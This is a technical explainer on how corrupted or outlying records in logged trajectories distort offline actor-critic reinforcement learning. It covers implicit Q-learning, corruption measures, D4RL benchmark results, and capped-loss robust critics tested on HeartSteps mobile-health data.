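# Outliers in logged trajectories: how they distort actor-critic reinforcement learning, and the robust estimators used against them

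## Logged data, actors, critics and corrupted records

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns from numerical rewards which action to take in which situation. Usually it learns by trial and error, acting and then adjusting to the results. In offline reinforcement learning, the program instead receives a fixed log of an earlier decision-maker's actions and their results, and has to find a better way of acting from that log alone. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) lists healthcare, education and robotics among the fields that could use this. Such fields often have plenty of old records, and letting an untrained program experiment in them can be expensive or dangerous.

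Actor-critic methods, a family of reinforcement learning methods, fit an estimate of future reward to the logged steps, then shift the choice of actions towards those with higher estimates. If some logged steps contain large errors, they distort the estimate and, through it, the choice of actions. Statisticians have long had tools for data with such outliers, known as robust estimation, and researchers have applied many of them to actor-critic learning.

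### States, values and the two halves of the learner

*Robust Actor-Critic Contextual Bandit for Mobile Health (mHealth) Interventions* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2018) uses data from HeartSteps, a 42-day trial in which 50 participants occasionally received suggestions to get up and move. Each participant had five decision points a day, or 210 in total. For each decision point, the log contains a state (the weather, the participant's engagement, and how tired they were of the messages), an action (send a suggestion or don't) and a reward (the number of steps the participant took over the next three hours). Together with the next state, these form one record, also called a transition.

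The usual model for such data is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s'|s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after action $a$ in state $s$, a reward function $r(s,a)$, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. The aim is to find a policy that maximizes the expected discounted return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts a bit more than a third as much as the same reward now.

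Two functions measure how good things are under a policy:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\big[V^\pi(s')\big].$$

$V$ is the expected return from a state. $Q$ is the expected return after taking a particular action in that state and then following the policy. The difference $Q - V$ is the action's advantage. The equation for $Q$ is recursive. The value of each step depends on the value of the next, so an error in one record can spread to the value estimates for sound records.

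The behaviour policy is whatever chose the actions in the log: a doctor, a hand-written controller, a half-trained program, or a mixture of these. The learner typically has no access to this policy beyond the actions it chose.

How does one improve a policy with adjustable parameters $\theta$? The policy gradient theorem, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces to work by Sutton and colleagues in 2000, gives the direction in which to move $\theta$. Up to a constant factor it is

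$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) \;\propto\; \mathbb{E}_{s,\,a\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a|s)\; Q^{\pi_\theta}(s,a)\big],$$

where $J$ is the expected return and the states come from running the policy itself. In words: push up the log-probability of each action in proportion to its $Q$. The theorem is useful because a change of policy also changes which states come up, and the formula does not require anyone to differentiate that effect.

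In practice, $Q$ is unknown and has to be estimated. An older algorithm, REINFORCE, uses the return that actually followed, which is an unbiased estimate but requires a great deal of data. Actor-critic methods use a learned approximation instead. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Control* (2026) gives the standard names, calling the policy the actor and the learned approximation the critic. Each is used to improve the other. Zhu and colleagues started from a very simple version that treats the action as affecting only the immediate reward, so the critic is a linear regression of step counts on features of the state and action, and the actor is the policy with the highest average predicted step count.

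When actions have later consequences, the critic must account for rewards that come after the logged one. Most methods estimate these with the critic itself. For each record, they fit the critic to a target, which is the logged reward plus the discounted estimated value of the next state. Offline, this causes a problem even when every record is correct. A natural target uses the best action available in the next state, $r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')$, and the maximum is taken over actions that may not appear anywhere in the log. The critic's estimates for those actions are guesses, and the maximum tends to select guesses that are too high. An online learner would discover the error by trying the overrated action, which an offline learner can't do.

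### Implicit Q-learning

Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning*, avoided this problem by never evaluating the critic at an action that isn't in the log. Their method, IQL, is a good running example because it fits in three short formulas and held up better under corruption than the other standard methods tested by Yang, Zhong and colleagues (2023) in *Towards Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning under Diverse Data Corruption*.

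IQL trains three functions, $Q$, $V$ and the policy $\pi$, each with its own loss. The loss for $Q$ is ordinary least squares on the target:

$$L_Q = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')}\big[(r + \gamma V(s') - Q(s,a))^2\big].$$

Least squares fits the mean, so $Q(s,a)$ averages over the luck of which state happened to come next.

The loss for $V$ is a lopsided version of least squares, expectile regression:

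$$L_V = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\,|\tau - \mathbf{1}(u<0)|\,u^2\,\big], \qquad u = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Here $\mathbf{1}(u<0)$ equals 1 when $u$ is negative and 0 otherwise. With $\tau = 0.5$ the loss is symmetric and $V$ is the average of the logged actions' values. With $\tau$ above 0.5, actions better than $V(s)$ carry more weight than worse ones, which raises $V$. If a state has two equally frequent logged actions with values 0 and 10, the minimising $V$ is $10\tau$: 5 at $\tau = 0.5$, 7 at $\tau = 0.7$ and 9 at $\tau = 0.9$. As $\tau$ approaches 1, $V$ approaches the value of the best logged action. Kostrikov and colleagues prove this limit for any random variable with bounded support. A $\tau$ close to 1 therefore gives approximately the maximum in the natural target without evaluating any unlogged action.

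Using a separate $V$ helps distinguish good actions from lucky transitions, since either can produce a high target. Applying the lopsided loss directly to the targets would give an upper expectile that is raised by both. Fitting $Q$ first averages over the transitions, so the lopsided loss can then favour better actions in $V$ without also favouring lucky transitions.

The policy loss is imitation with weights:

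$$L_\pi = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\big[\exp\!\big(\beta\,(Q(s,a) - V(s))\big)\,\log \pi(a|s)\big].$$

The original paper prints the expression without the minus sign, as a quantity to maximise, while *Test-time Offline Reinforcement Learning on Goal-related Experience* (2025) writes it as a loss. The policy learns to copy the logged actions, with more weight on those with a high advantage. At $\beta = 0$ all weights equal 1 and the method reduces to behaviour cloning, which is plain copying of the log. A large $\beta$ brings it close to always picking the best logged action. Yang and colleagues use $\beta = 3$ and $\tau = 0.7$ in all their experiments. At that $\beta$, an action with an advantage of +1 gets a weight of about 20 and one with an advantage of −1 gets about 0.05, roughly 400 times less, so an error of one or two units in the critic substantially changes what the policy copies.

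In practice, IQL trains two copies of $Q$ and uses the smaller value to guard against overestimates. Unlike in the textbook actor-critic loop, the critic influences the actor but the actor does not influence the critic, so one can train the policy after the value functions are finished.

Of the three losses, only the loss for $Q$ uses the reward and the next state, so a false reward can affect the policy only through the critic. All three losses use the state and the action, so a false action distorts the critic and also gives the policy a wrong action to imitate.

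### Where bad records come from, and what is not a bad record

Zhu and colleagues list three sources of outliers in mobile health data. Wearable devices measure states and rewards unreliably under some conditions. Mobile networks drop out, so states never reach the log and suggestions never reach the participant. Participants annoyed by the questionnaires tick boxes at random or leave them blank. The paper uses the term "outliers" a little loosely, since a blank answer is a missing value and a random tick on a five-point scale looks like any other tick.

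People who label data can also corrupt it. Yang and colleagues give the example of human feedback collected to train chatbots, where annotators may give wrong answers by accident or deliberately assign higher rewards to harmful responses. *Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) addresses outright tampering. Its examples are stickers on traffic signs that vehicles then misread, fake reviews that distort recommendations, and social media users who taught a chatbot to make racist remarks. Any part of a record may be false. A false next state is usually called dynamics corruption, because the log then misrepresents how the environment changes.

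Two other kinds of record are easy to mistake for false ones: extreme but true rewards, and true records of poor actions. Three invented cases based on HeartSteps show the difference. In the first, a wristband left on a desk logs zero steps for someone who walked for an hour, so the record is false. In the second, a participant goes hiking and logs 20,000 steps in three hours, ten times the usual figure. This record is true, and where such extreme values are common, the rewards are heavy-tailed. Because $Q$ is an expected value, it should include the hike, and a method that discards it gets a less variable estimate of the wrong quantity. In the third, a participant who is sick of the messages gets another one and stays on the sofa. The record of zero steps is true, and a learner needs it to learn to stop sending messages to people like that.

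A corrupted record and a genuine one can look identical in the log. This causes much of the trouble with robust methods, since most of them rely on how badly a record fits, and a record can fit badly because it is false, because it is rare, or because the critic has not yet learned that part of the problem.

*Corruption-Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with General Function Approximation* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes training-time attacks, which corrupt the data the learner sees, from test-time attacks, where the data are clean and the policy faces an adversary only once it is in use. Much of the literature on "robust offline reinforcement learning" concerns test-time attacks. Evidence that a trained policy tolerates a noisy camera does not show that the policy could be trained from a falsified log.

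### Two measures of corruption

The simplest measure of corruption is the fraction of records affected, $\varepsilon$. Zhang and colleagues start with a clean log of $N$ records. An adversary inspects the whole log and replaces any $\varepsilon N$ records with arbitrary states, actions and rewards, and the learner receives the altered log. The contamination fraction $\varepsilon$ limits the number of false records but not the size of the errors in them. This model extends one that statisticians have used since Huber's work in the 1960s. It is deliberately harsh, because the adversary chooses its records after seeing the data.

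Ye and colleagues add up error instead of counting records. For a function $g$ that assigns values to states, let $(\mathcal{T}g)(s,a)$ be the expected reward plus the expected $g$ of the next state in the true environment, and let $\mathcal{T}_i g$ be the same quantity in the corrupted environment that produced trajectory $i$. Their cumulative corruption $\zeta$ bounds the total gap over $n$ trajectories of $H$ steps each:

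$$\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|(\mathcal{T}^h g^{h+1} - \mathcal{T}_i^h g^{h+1})(s_i^h,a_i^h)\big| \;\le\; \zeta .$$

$\zeta$ is the total distance by which corruption has shifted the expected targets. The definition uses distance rather than a count of edits because the adversary in this setting interferes during data collection. One altered step then changes everything after it in that trajectory, so it makes little sense to ask which later records are "edited". Zhang and colleagues instead assume that the adversary acts only after collection has ended.

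Two datasets can have the same $\zeta$ but very different $\varepsilon$. Shifting the targets of 10 records out of 1,000 by 1 each gives $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\zeta = 10$. A slightly miscalibrated sensor might instead shift all 1,000 targets by 0.01, which also gives $\zeta = 10$ but makes $\varepsilon = 1$. If values run from 0 to 1 and each false record moves its target by 1, then $\varepsilon = \zeta/(nH)$. Ye and colleagues use this conversion when comparing their results with earlier ones.

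Readers who consult the papers will find some differences in notation. Yang and colleagues also write $\zeta$, but their $\zeta$ includes a term for false states and actions. This term is the logarithm of how far the corruption has distorted the logged action probabilities. They write $c$ for the share of corrupted records and $\varepsilon$ for the size of the noise.

### The usual test

Most experiments in this area start from *D4RL* (Fu, Nachum and colleagues, 2020), a collection of logs and simulators released so that offline methods could be compared on equal terms. The most often used are three simulated walking and running robots, Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d. Each has a "medium-replay" log, which contains every record from a learning program's training, from the start until it reached a middling level of skill. In the original release these logs held about 101,000 to 201,000 records.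 They contain many poor actions but no false records before anyone tampers with them.

The tampering protocol comes from Yang and colleagues. In their main experiments they take 30% of the records and corrupt one element at a time:

| Element | Random corruption | Adversarial corruption |
|---|---|---|
| State | Uniform noise within ±1 standard deviation, separately in each dimension | Within the same range, the state to which a critic trained on clean data gives the lowest value |
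| Action | The same | Within the same range, the action with the lowest value |
| Reward | A random number between −30 and 30 in place of the true reward | The true reward times −1 |
| Next state | The same noise as for states | Within the same range, the next state with the lowest value |

The adversarial states, actions and next states are found by 100 steps of gradient descent. A mixed setting corrupts all four elements, with a separate random draw of records for each. At a rate of 20% per element, about 59% of all records contain at least one corrupted element.

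Yang and colleagues chose a range of ±30 for random rewards because offline methods had tolerated small random errors in the reward, so the common shorthand "30% of records at a scale of one standard deviation" does not apply to rewards. The noise in states and actions is mild. Uniform noise within one standard deviation moves a value by half a standard deviation on average, and many of the resulting values would not look like outliers. This is therefore a test of many moderate errors, and only the random rewards come close to the case of a few extreme ones.

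After training, the policy runs in the clean simulator, for 10 episodes of at most 1,000 steps, and the experimenters average the results over four random seeds. Fu and colleagues define the score as

$$100 \times \frac{\text{score} - \text{random score}}{\text{expert score} - \text{random score}},$$

so that 0 is the return of a program taking actions uniformly at random and 100 is the return of an expert, for these robots a program trained online with a strong actor-critic method. A policy can do worse than random and score below 0, or beat the expert and score above 100. Both happen.

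A simulator is the practical choice because it allows direct measurement. Fu and colleagues consider judging a new policy from an old log alone not yet reliable. They also warn that tuning a method's settings in the simulator produces scores that a truly offline user should not expect. They list random environments, such as finance, healthcare and advertising, among the things D4RL does not explore in depth. One would look for extreme but true rewards in those environments, so a defence that wrongly discards such rewards could pass this test unnoticed.

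## How a few bad records distort the critic and the actor

Suppose a log contains 100 records of one action in one state. The action always earns a reward of 1 and has no later consequences, but a fault replaces two of the logged rewards with −50. A critic that minimises squared error estimates the action's value as the average of its logged rewards, so the estimate falls from 1 to (98 − 100)/100 = −0.02. If the log also contains accurate records of a second action worth 0.8, the actor switches to the second action and loses 0.2 in reward on every visit to the state.

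The actor switches because the critic's error, 1.02, is larger than the gap between the two actions. With false rewards of −8, the estimate would have been 0.82, and the actor would have stayed with the better action. If an actor always takes the highest-rated action, an error in the critic does no harm until it changes which action is rated highest. The loss is then the true difference in value between the two actions, however large the error was.

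Under squared error, each record pulls on the estimate $q$ in proportion to the distance between $q$ and the record's reward $r$, because the derivative of $(r-q)^2$ with respect to $q$ is $-2(r-q)$. At the minimum the pulls balance. Ignoring the common factor of 2, the 98 sound records pull upwards with 98 × 1.02 = 99.96 and the two false ones pull downwards with 2 × 49.98 = 99.96. The pull of a single record has no limit. In this example, one false reward below −19 is enough to change the actor's choice. With 10,000 records instead of 100, one false reward could still change it, but would have to be below −1,999.

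### How errors reach other states

When actions have later consequences, as most do, an error of −1.02 in one state's value shifts the target of the state before it by −1.02γ. With γ = 0.99, the error is about −1.01 one step back and −0.37 a hundred steps back. Every state that can lead to the damaged one receives some of the error, and a state that leads there half the time receives half as much.

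Reward errors at different states add up in the critic's value estimates. In a task that never ends, if false rewards lower the average reward by 1.02 at every state, all values fall by 1.02/(1 − γ), or 102 when γ = 0.99, but the order of the actions stays the same. False records do harm when they affect some states or actions more than others.

Errors also spread between states when the critic is a regression or a neural network, because it uses the same parameters for many states. A table with a separate entry for every state would not spread them this way. If a critic for the HeartSteps data has one weight for rain, a few falsely low step counts from rainy afternoons lower its prediction for every rainy afternoon. Even changes made after data collection, which *Multi-level Certified Defense Against Poisoning Attacks in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls transition-level poisoning,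 can therefore affect all of the critic's estimates.

Maity and Mitra (2025), in *Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data*, worked out where this process ends for a simple critic. They studied temporal-difference learning, which goes through the records one at a time and moves the value estimate a little towards each target. Their critic is linear, with weights θ, and it evaluates a fixed policy. At each step the true reward arrives with probability 1 − ε and a false one, which may depend on the state, with probability ε. The weights then converge to

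$$\tilde\theta = (1-\varepsilon)\,\theta^{*} + \varepsilon\,\theta_C ,$$

where θ\* is the solution for the true rewards and $\theta_C$ is the solution the algorithm would reach if every reward were false. The 100-reward example has the same form: 0.98 × 1 + 0.02 × (−50).

An adversary can move the critic to a point $w$ by choosing false rewards for which $\theta_C = (w - (1-\varepsilon)\theta^{*})/\varepsilon$. Maity and Mitra prove that such rewards exist for every $w$ and every ε above zero. Halving ε roughly doubles the size of the false rewards required. Maity and Mitra also plot a case in which the mean squared error is large with one false reward in a thousand. The theorem assumes that the adversary knows the process and can log a reward of any size. If the learner rejects rewards outside a known range, the adversary can shift the critic only by a limited amount, proportional to ε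 and the width of the range.

Extreme rewards can cause similar trouble even when they are recorded correctly. In *Provably Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2023) ran ordinary temporal-difference learning on a random process with 64 states, γ = 0.9 and a linear critic with four features. To each reward they added noise from a Pareto distribution with tail index 1.4, shifted to have mean zero. With this tail index, the chance of a value above $x$ falls as $x^{-1.4}$, and the variance is infinite. About one draw in 630 exceeds 100, and about one in 16,000 exceeds 1,000.

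The algorithm used a small step size, averaged its successive estimates, and moved the weights back whenever they left a ball of radius 30. The error still did not decay, and sometimes grew, because a noticeable share of the runs went badly wrong. Cayci and Eryilmaz saw the same failure in two processes with 256 states and a tail index of 1.2. A version that skips oversized updates did well on the same data.

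The mean of such rewards exists, and a plain average approaches it very slowly. At a tail index of 1.4, the typical error of an average over $n$ values shrinks roughly as $n^{-0.29}$. Cutting the error to a tenth takes about 3,000 times as much data, compared with 100 times when the variance is finite.

### From the critic to the actor

Many actors make an action more likely when its advantage is positive and less likely when it is negative. In the opening example, suppose the policy chooses both actions equally often. With sound data, their average value is 0.9, so the better action has an advantage of +0.1 and the other has −0.1. The two false rewards lower the average to 0.39 and change the advantages to −0.41 for the better action and +0.41 for the other. The actor now moves away from the better action about four times as strongly as it would have moved towards it.

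IQL uses exponential weights, so the ratio of the weights for two actions in the same state is $\exp(\beta(Q_1 - Q_2))$. With β = 3, the better action starts with 1.8 times the weight of the other, but the false rewards reduce this ratio to 0.085. If both actions are equally common in the log, the policy's probability of choosing the better one drops from 65% to 8%.

With exponential weights, overestimating a record's value can do more harm than underestimating it. If the value is far too low, the record's weight falls to nearly zero and the policy loses one example to copy. If the value is too high by 3, the weight grows by a factor of about 8,000, and that record can outweigh thousands of sound ones unless the implementation caps the weights.

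An actor that searches for the action with the highest $Q$ is even more exposed, because taking the maximum tends to select overestimated values. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (2015) showed that estimation errors of any kind can cause this overestimation, whether they come from noise in the environment or a poor fit. If ten actions are all worth 0 and the critic's errors are independent and normal with a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages about 1.5.

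Yang and colleagues tested such an actor by keeping IQL's value functions and replacing its weighted imitation with an actor trained to maximize $Q$. They corrupted 10% of the records for each of the four elements on Hopper and Walker2d. The modified method scored close to zero, far below plain imitation of the log. They conclude that weighted imitation contributes more to IQL's robustness than its asymmetric value loss does. However, the comparison covers only corrupted logs. An unconstrained actor can also fail on a clean log by choosing unlogged actions whose value the critic overestimates, so some of the collapse may not be due to false records.

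False actions in the log directly affect an actor trained to imitate logged actions. If the log records $\hat a$ instead of the true action $a$, the reward and next state are still the ones that followed $a$. The critic therefore attributes the outcome of $a$ to $\hat a$, and the better $a$ was, the more weight the actor gives to copying $\hat a$.

### Damage by element

When Yang and colleagues ran their tests, the strongest offline methods were pessimistic ones, which lower the estimated values of actions that the log does not support. EDAC and MSG train several critics together, as an ensemble, and lower an estimate where the critics disagree. CQL (conservative Q-learning) adds a term to the critic's loss that pushes down the values of unlogged actions. None of the three had a defence against false records.

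With 30% of the records randomly corrupted, EDAC lost 68.5% of its clean-data score on average, MSG 61.5% and CQL 42.3%. IQL lost 31.2%. These averages hide large differences between the elements, as the scores for Hopper show:

| Corrupted element (random, 30% of records) | EDAC | MSG | CQL | IQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 1.0 | 6.9 | 42.8 | 52.0 | 21.5 |
| Actions | 100.8 | 37.6 | 69.8 | 76.3 | 22.8 |
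| Rewards | 2.6 | 24.9 | 70.8 | 69.7 | 19.5 |
| Next states | 0.8 | 12.4 | 0.8 | 1.3 | 19.5 |

A single robustness figure would be misleading for both EDAC and IQL, because their performance depends on which part of the data is corrupted. EDAC matches the expert when the actions are corrupted, but its agent hardly moves when anything else is. IQL has the best average score of the undefended methods but scores only 1.3 when the next states are corrupted.

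The effect of false rewards depends on how they change the average reward. Replacing 30% of the rewards with random numbers centred on zero leaves an expected reward of 0.7 times the true one, which does not change the order of the actions. Multiplying 30% of them by −1 leaves 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 times the true reward, which also preserves the order. This "adversarial" corruption is therefore much gentler than the attack in Maity and Mitra's theorem, which can target particular states. EDAC scored higher on all three robots with the flipped rewards than with the random ones, which suggests that large noise hurts it more than a weakened signal.

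Results at double the scale support this reading. If the false rewards are −2 times the true ones, the expected reward is 0.1 times the true reward, and IQL fell from 73.5 to 22.9 on Walker2d and from 57.3 to 24.7 on Hopper. Rewards this small produce small advantages, which give all logged actions nearly equal weight, so IQL should behave much like plain copying, which scored 16.0 and 19.5. Doubling the range of the random rewards to ±60 leaves the expected reward at 0.7 times the true reward, and IQL's scores fell much less, to 56.0 and 62.1.

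Uniform noise in the actions partly cancels out. An actor fitted by least squares learns the average of the actions it copies, and noise centred on zero leaves that average unchanged. In methods like EDAC, which never copy logged actions, the noise makes the critic less able to distinguish good actions from bad ones but does not necessarily change which action it rates highest. Larger noise, or noise with a consistent direction, can do more damage. At twice the scale, EDAC's score fell from 100.8 to 31.9 on Hopper, though only from 83.2 to 77.5 on Walker2d. With adversarially chosen actions at the original scale, it scored 25.7 on Hopper. The same attack reduced behaviour cloning's score on HalfCheetah to 14.0, from 35.8 with uncorrupted states and actions.

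**States.** A false state attaches a true action and its true outcome to the wrong situation, which misleads both the critic and the actor. Adding noise to each dimension separately can also produce postures the robot never takes, so the learner trains partly on states it will not meet. Yang and colleagues use this mismatch to explain why their own robust method struggled most with false states. A single extreme state can pull the fitted function much further than the moderate noise in these tests.

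Xu and Chen (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of Offline Reinforcement Learning Under Data Corruption via Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, propose a different cause. They suggest that corruption leads training into sharp minima, parameter settings where a small step in any direction raises the loss steeply, and that these settings generalise badly. An optimiser designed to find flatter minima improved both IQL and a defended version of it. That fits their explanation, although flatter minima might help for other reasons.

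Corruption rates below 30% also do damage. On Walker2d, EDAC and MSG performed much worse when 10% of the states, rewards or next states were false. *Improving Generalization and Robustness in Offline Reinforcement Learning via Boundary-Aware Data Augmentation* (2026) reports that undefended CQL also performed substantially worse on three logs of a simulated kitchen robot after Gaussian noise altered 20,000 of 100,000 records.

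The kind of log also affects the results, so it would be rash to rank the four elements by danger from one kind alone. Yang and colleagues repeated the random tests on logs made up half of expert runs and half of middling ones. With false next states, IQL scored 69.7 on Hopper with the mixed log, against 1.3 with the medium-replay log. With false states, it scored lower with the mixed log, 23.2 against 52.0, though with a spread of 33.6 across the four training runs.

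### False next states and heavy-tailed targets

In a clean log, the next state of one record is usually the state of the following record, so when the critic computes $V(s')$ for a target, it is usually evaluating a state it was trained on. A false next state may appear nowhere else in the log. The critic then has to extrapolate its value, and that estimate goes into the target as if it were data.

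A false next state can also cause a larger error than a false reward. With γ = 0.99, a value can be up to 100 times the largest single reward, and confusing a robot in full stride with one about to fall can move the target by a large part of that range. Most false next states will cause small errors, but a few will cause huge ones.

Yang and colleagues measured how heavy-tailed the targets were using kurtosis, the average fourth power of the deviations from the mean divided by the square of the variance. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and heavier tails give higher values. They sampled 2,048 targets after training IQL on Hopper and Walker2d. False rewards hardly changed the shape of the distribution on Hopper, while false next states made it heavy-tailed, with a kurtosis well above that of the clean log. Higher kurtosis generally went with lower returns.

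Kurtosis describes the shape of a distribution but not the size of the errors. The 100 rewards in the opening example have a kurtosis of 48, and would still have it if the two false ones were −5, which would do far less harm. Kurtosis is also unreliable when tails are very heavy. *On Proximal Policy Optimization's Heavy-tailed Gradients* (2021), which recommends kurtosis as a stand-in for heavy-tailedness, notes that it is undefined for a tail index below 4. In simulations with a tail index of 2, the measured value grew almost exponentially with the sample size, so a value from 2,048 samples is best compared only with values from samples of the same size.

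In *Robust Policy Expansion for Offline-to-Online RL under Diverse Data Corruption*, He, Ye and colleagues (2025) confirmed that heavy-tailed targets arise mainly from false next states, then measured the policy's kurtosis too. Using 5,000 samples from policies trained on Hopper, they found heavy tails under random attacks on any of the elements. These tails were heavier than those of the targets, and heaviest with false rewards. The policy IQL learned from the clean log had a kurtosis of about 0.3. Their printed formula cannot give a value below 1, so this is presumably the excess over the normal distribution's 3.

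A heavy-tailed policy occasionally chooses actions far from its usual ones. This has little effect in the standard test, where the policy always takes its most probable action. It matters when the policy goes on to explore and learn online, because the stray actions lead to long, unhelpful trajectories, as He and colleagues found in a small maze.

### When the smaller of two estimates keeps falling

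IQL takes the minimum of two critics to limit overestimates. This technique, called clipped double Q-learning, comes from *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018). The paper accepts that the minimum may be too low, because an actor tends to avoid actions whose values are underestimated, so the error spreads less through the policy than an overestimate would.

The underestimate grows as the critics disagree more. If their errors are independent and normal with standard deviation σ, the smaller estimate is 0.56σ too low on average. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses a similar model, with correlated errors, and concludes that more variable rewards increase the underestimate.

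Taking the minimum of two critics' estimates gives some protection against corruption. Critics tend to disagree more about corrupted records, so the minimum lowers those records' estimated values and the policy copies them less. Yang and colleagues found that IQL with a single critic did worse than the usual two-critic version in most of their corruption settings, but better when the next states were corrupted. In that setting, the two-critic version's average $Q$ on Hopper kept falling during training, to large negative values, and its returns fell too. They attribute this to repeatedly taking the minimum over heavy-tailed targets.

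The values can fall without limit only if the disagreement grows as they fall. A constant disagreement causes a large but finite loss; if each backup lowers the values by 0.56σ, the total loss is 0.56σ/(1 − γ), or 56σ at γ = 0.99. *Parameter-free Reduction of the Estimation Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* likewise treats underestimation as an error that does not accumulate.

As a simplified calculation, suppose the estimates have already turned negative and the critics' errors have a standard deviation equal to a fraction $k$ of the estimate's size. Each round of fitting then multiplies the estimate by about γ(1 + 0.56$k$) before adding the reward. At γ = 0.99, this factor exceeds 1 once $k$ passes only 1.8%, and a sufficiently negative estimate then moves further from zero every round. The lopsided loss in IQL pushes values upwards and would raise the threshold somewhat. Taking the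 minimum over more critics would lower it, to about 0.7% with ten independent ones. EDAC takes the minimum over a larger ensemble, which may partly explain its score of 0.8 on Hopper with false next states.

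## Discarding or clipping extreme errors in the critic

The bluntest way to keep a bad record from having unlimited influence is to give it none once its error passes a threshold. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2017) did this for mobile health in *Robust Contextual Bandit via the Capped-ℓ2 norm*, and Zhu and colleagues extended the method in 2018.

### The capped loss, step by step

The critic is the linear regression described earlier, with predictions $x(s,a)^\top w$. For HeartSteps, $x$ holds eight numbers: a constant, the three state variables, the action, and the action multiplied by each state variable. The ordinary way to find the weights $w$ is ridge regression, which is least squares with a small penalty on large weights:

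$$\min_w \sum_i \big(r_i - x_i^\top w\big)^2 + \lambda \|w\|^2 .$$

This has a one-line solution, $w = (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1}Xr$, where the columns of $X$ are the records' features and $r$ lists their rewards. The capped version replaces each squared error with the smaller of itself and a threshold $T$:

$$\min_w \sum_i \min\big\{(r_i - x_i^\top w)^2,\; T\big\} + \lambda \|w\|^2 .$$

A record with a squared error above $T$ adds the constant $T$ to the sum. Small changes in $w$ don't affect that constant, so the record exerts no pull. The capped problem has no one-line solution, because the weights $w$ depend on which records count and vice versa. The method therefore alternates between the two:

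1. Fit $w$ to all the records by ordinary ridge regression.
2. Give each record a weight $u_i$ of 1 if its squared error is below $T$, and 0 otherwise.
3. Refit $w$ using only the records with weight 1.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no weight changes.

In the earlier example, 98 of the 100 logged rewards equal 1 and two equal −50. The first fit gives −0.02. With a cap of $T = 4$, the sound rewards, whose squared error is about 1.04, keep their weight of 1, and the false ones, whose squared error is about 2,498, get a weight of 0. The refit gives 1 (the ridge penalty is too small to matter). The squared errors are now 0 and 2,601, so the weights don't change and the procedure stops. With this estimate, the actor keeps the better action.

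How should one choose $T$? If the cap is too high, false records stay in. If it is too low, few records are left and the fit becomes unstable. Both papers borrow a rule from the boxplot, a standard way of drawing a distribution, which marks as outliers all values more than 1.5 interquartile ranges above the third quartile:

$$T = q_3 + 1.5 \times \mathrm{IQR}, \qquad \mathrm{IQR} = q_3 - q_1 .$$

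$q_1$ and $q_3$ are presumably the first and third quartiles of the squared errors, since the method compares $T$ with squared errors. The rule works only if the errors contain some ordinary noise. In the 100-reward example, the 98 sound errors are identical, so the quartiles coincide and the rule fails.

With normally distributed noise, the rule sets $T$ at about 3.2 times the noise variance and discards 7.6% of the records even when none of them is false. This does little harm when the noise is symmetric, because the method removes about as many high rewards as low ones, but it biases the result when the noise is skewed. Suppose an action earns 1 nine times out of ten and 11 the tenth time, for an average of 2. If the first fit is 2, setting $T = 4$ removes every reward of 11. The critic then values the action at 1, which is less than the value of an action that always earns 1.5.

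The actor reuses the weights from the critic. It maximises

$$J(\theta) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} u_i \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s_i)\; x(s_i,a)^\top w \;-\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2 ,$$

where $M$ is the number of records. The 2018 paper prints $u_i$ in front of the sum over $i$, where it has no meaning. It belongs inside, as in the 2017 paper.

Sharing the weights with the actor makes sense when the logged state is wrong, because the actor would otherwise be trained on a situation that never occurred. When only the reward is wrong, the actor loses a valid state, since its objective here doesn't use the logged reward.

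### Results on HeartSteps and on a four-state chain

The logs in these experiments come from a simulator built on HeartSteps, with 50 users and 210 decision points each. At every decision point, the behaviour policy sends a message with probability one half. To create outliers, the experimenters add noise of five times the average value to the states and rewards in a random share of each user's records. They also replace the actions in those records with random ones to imitate messages lost on a weak mobile network. To evaluate each learned policy, they run it for 5,000 decision points and average the reward over the last 4,000.

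The second test is a chain of four states, of which the middle two pay 100 and the outer two pay nothing. The table compares the ordinary actor-critic method with its capped version:

| Share of outliers | HeartSteps, ordinary | HeartSteps, capped | Chain, ordinary | Chain, capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1578 | 1578 | 52.2 | 52.2 |
| 1% | 1463 | 1578 | 31.4 | 50.8 |
| 3% | 1430 | 1578 | 35.2 | 51.1 |
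| 5% | 1383 | 1579 | 41.1 | 49.5 |
| 7% | 1366 | 1579 | 38.9 | 46.3 |
| 9% | 1352 | 1579 | 38.0 | 41.6 |

On HeartSteps, about two bad records per user lower the ordinary method's result by 115 steps, while the capped method loses nothing even when 9% of records are bad. These outliers are easy to spot, however, because five times the average reward is roughly 6,600 steps, and ordinary reward noise has a standard deviation of 1,500 steps by the simulator's equations.

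The chain is harder. With 9% outliers, the capped method has lost a fifth of its score and leads the ordinary one by less than four points, with a spread of 4 to 6 points in both. The ordinary method's scores are worst at 1%, recover until 5% and then fall again. Zhu and colleagues don't explain this pattern, so the chain results are weak evidence about how damage grows with the share of outliers.

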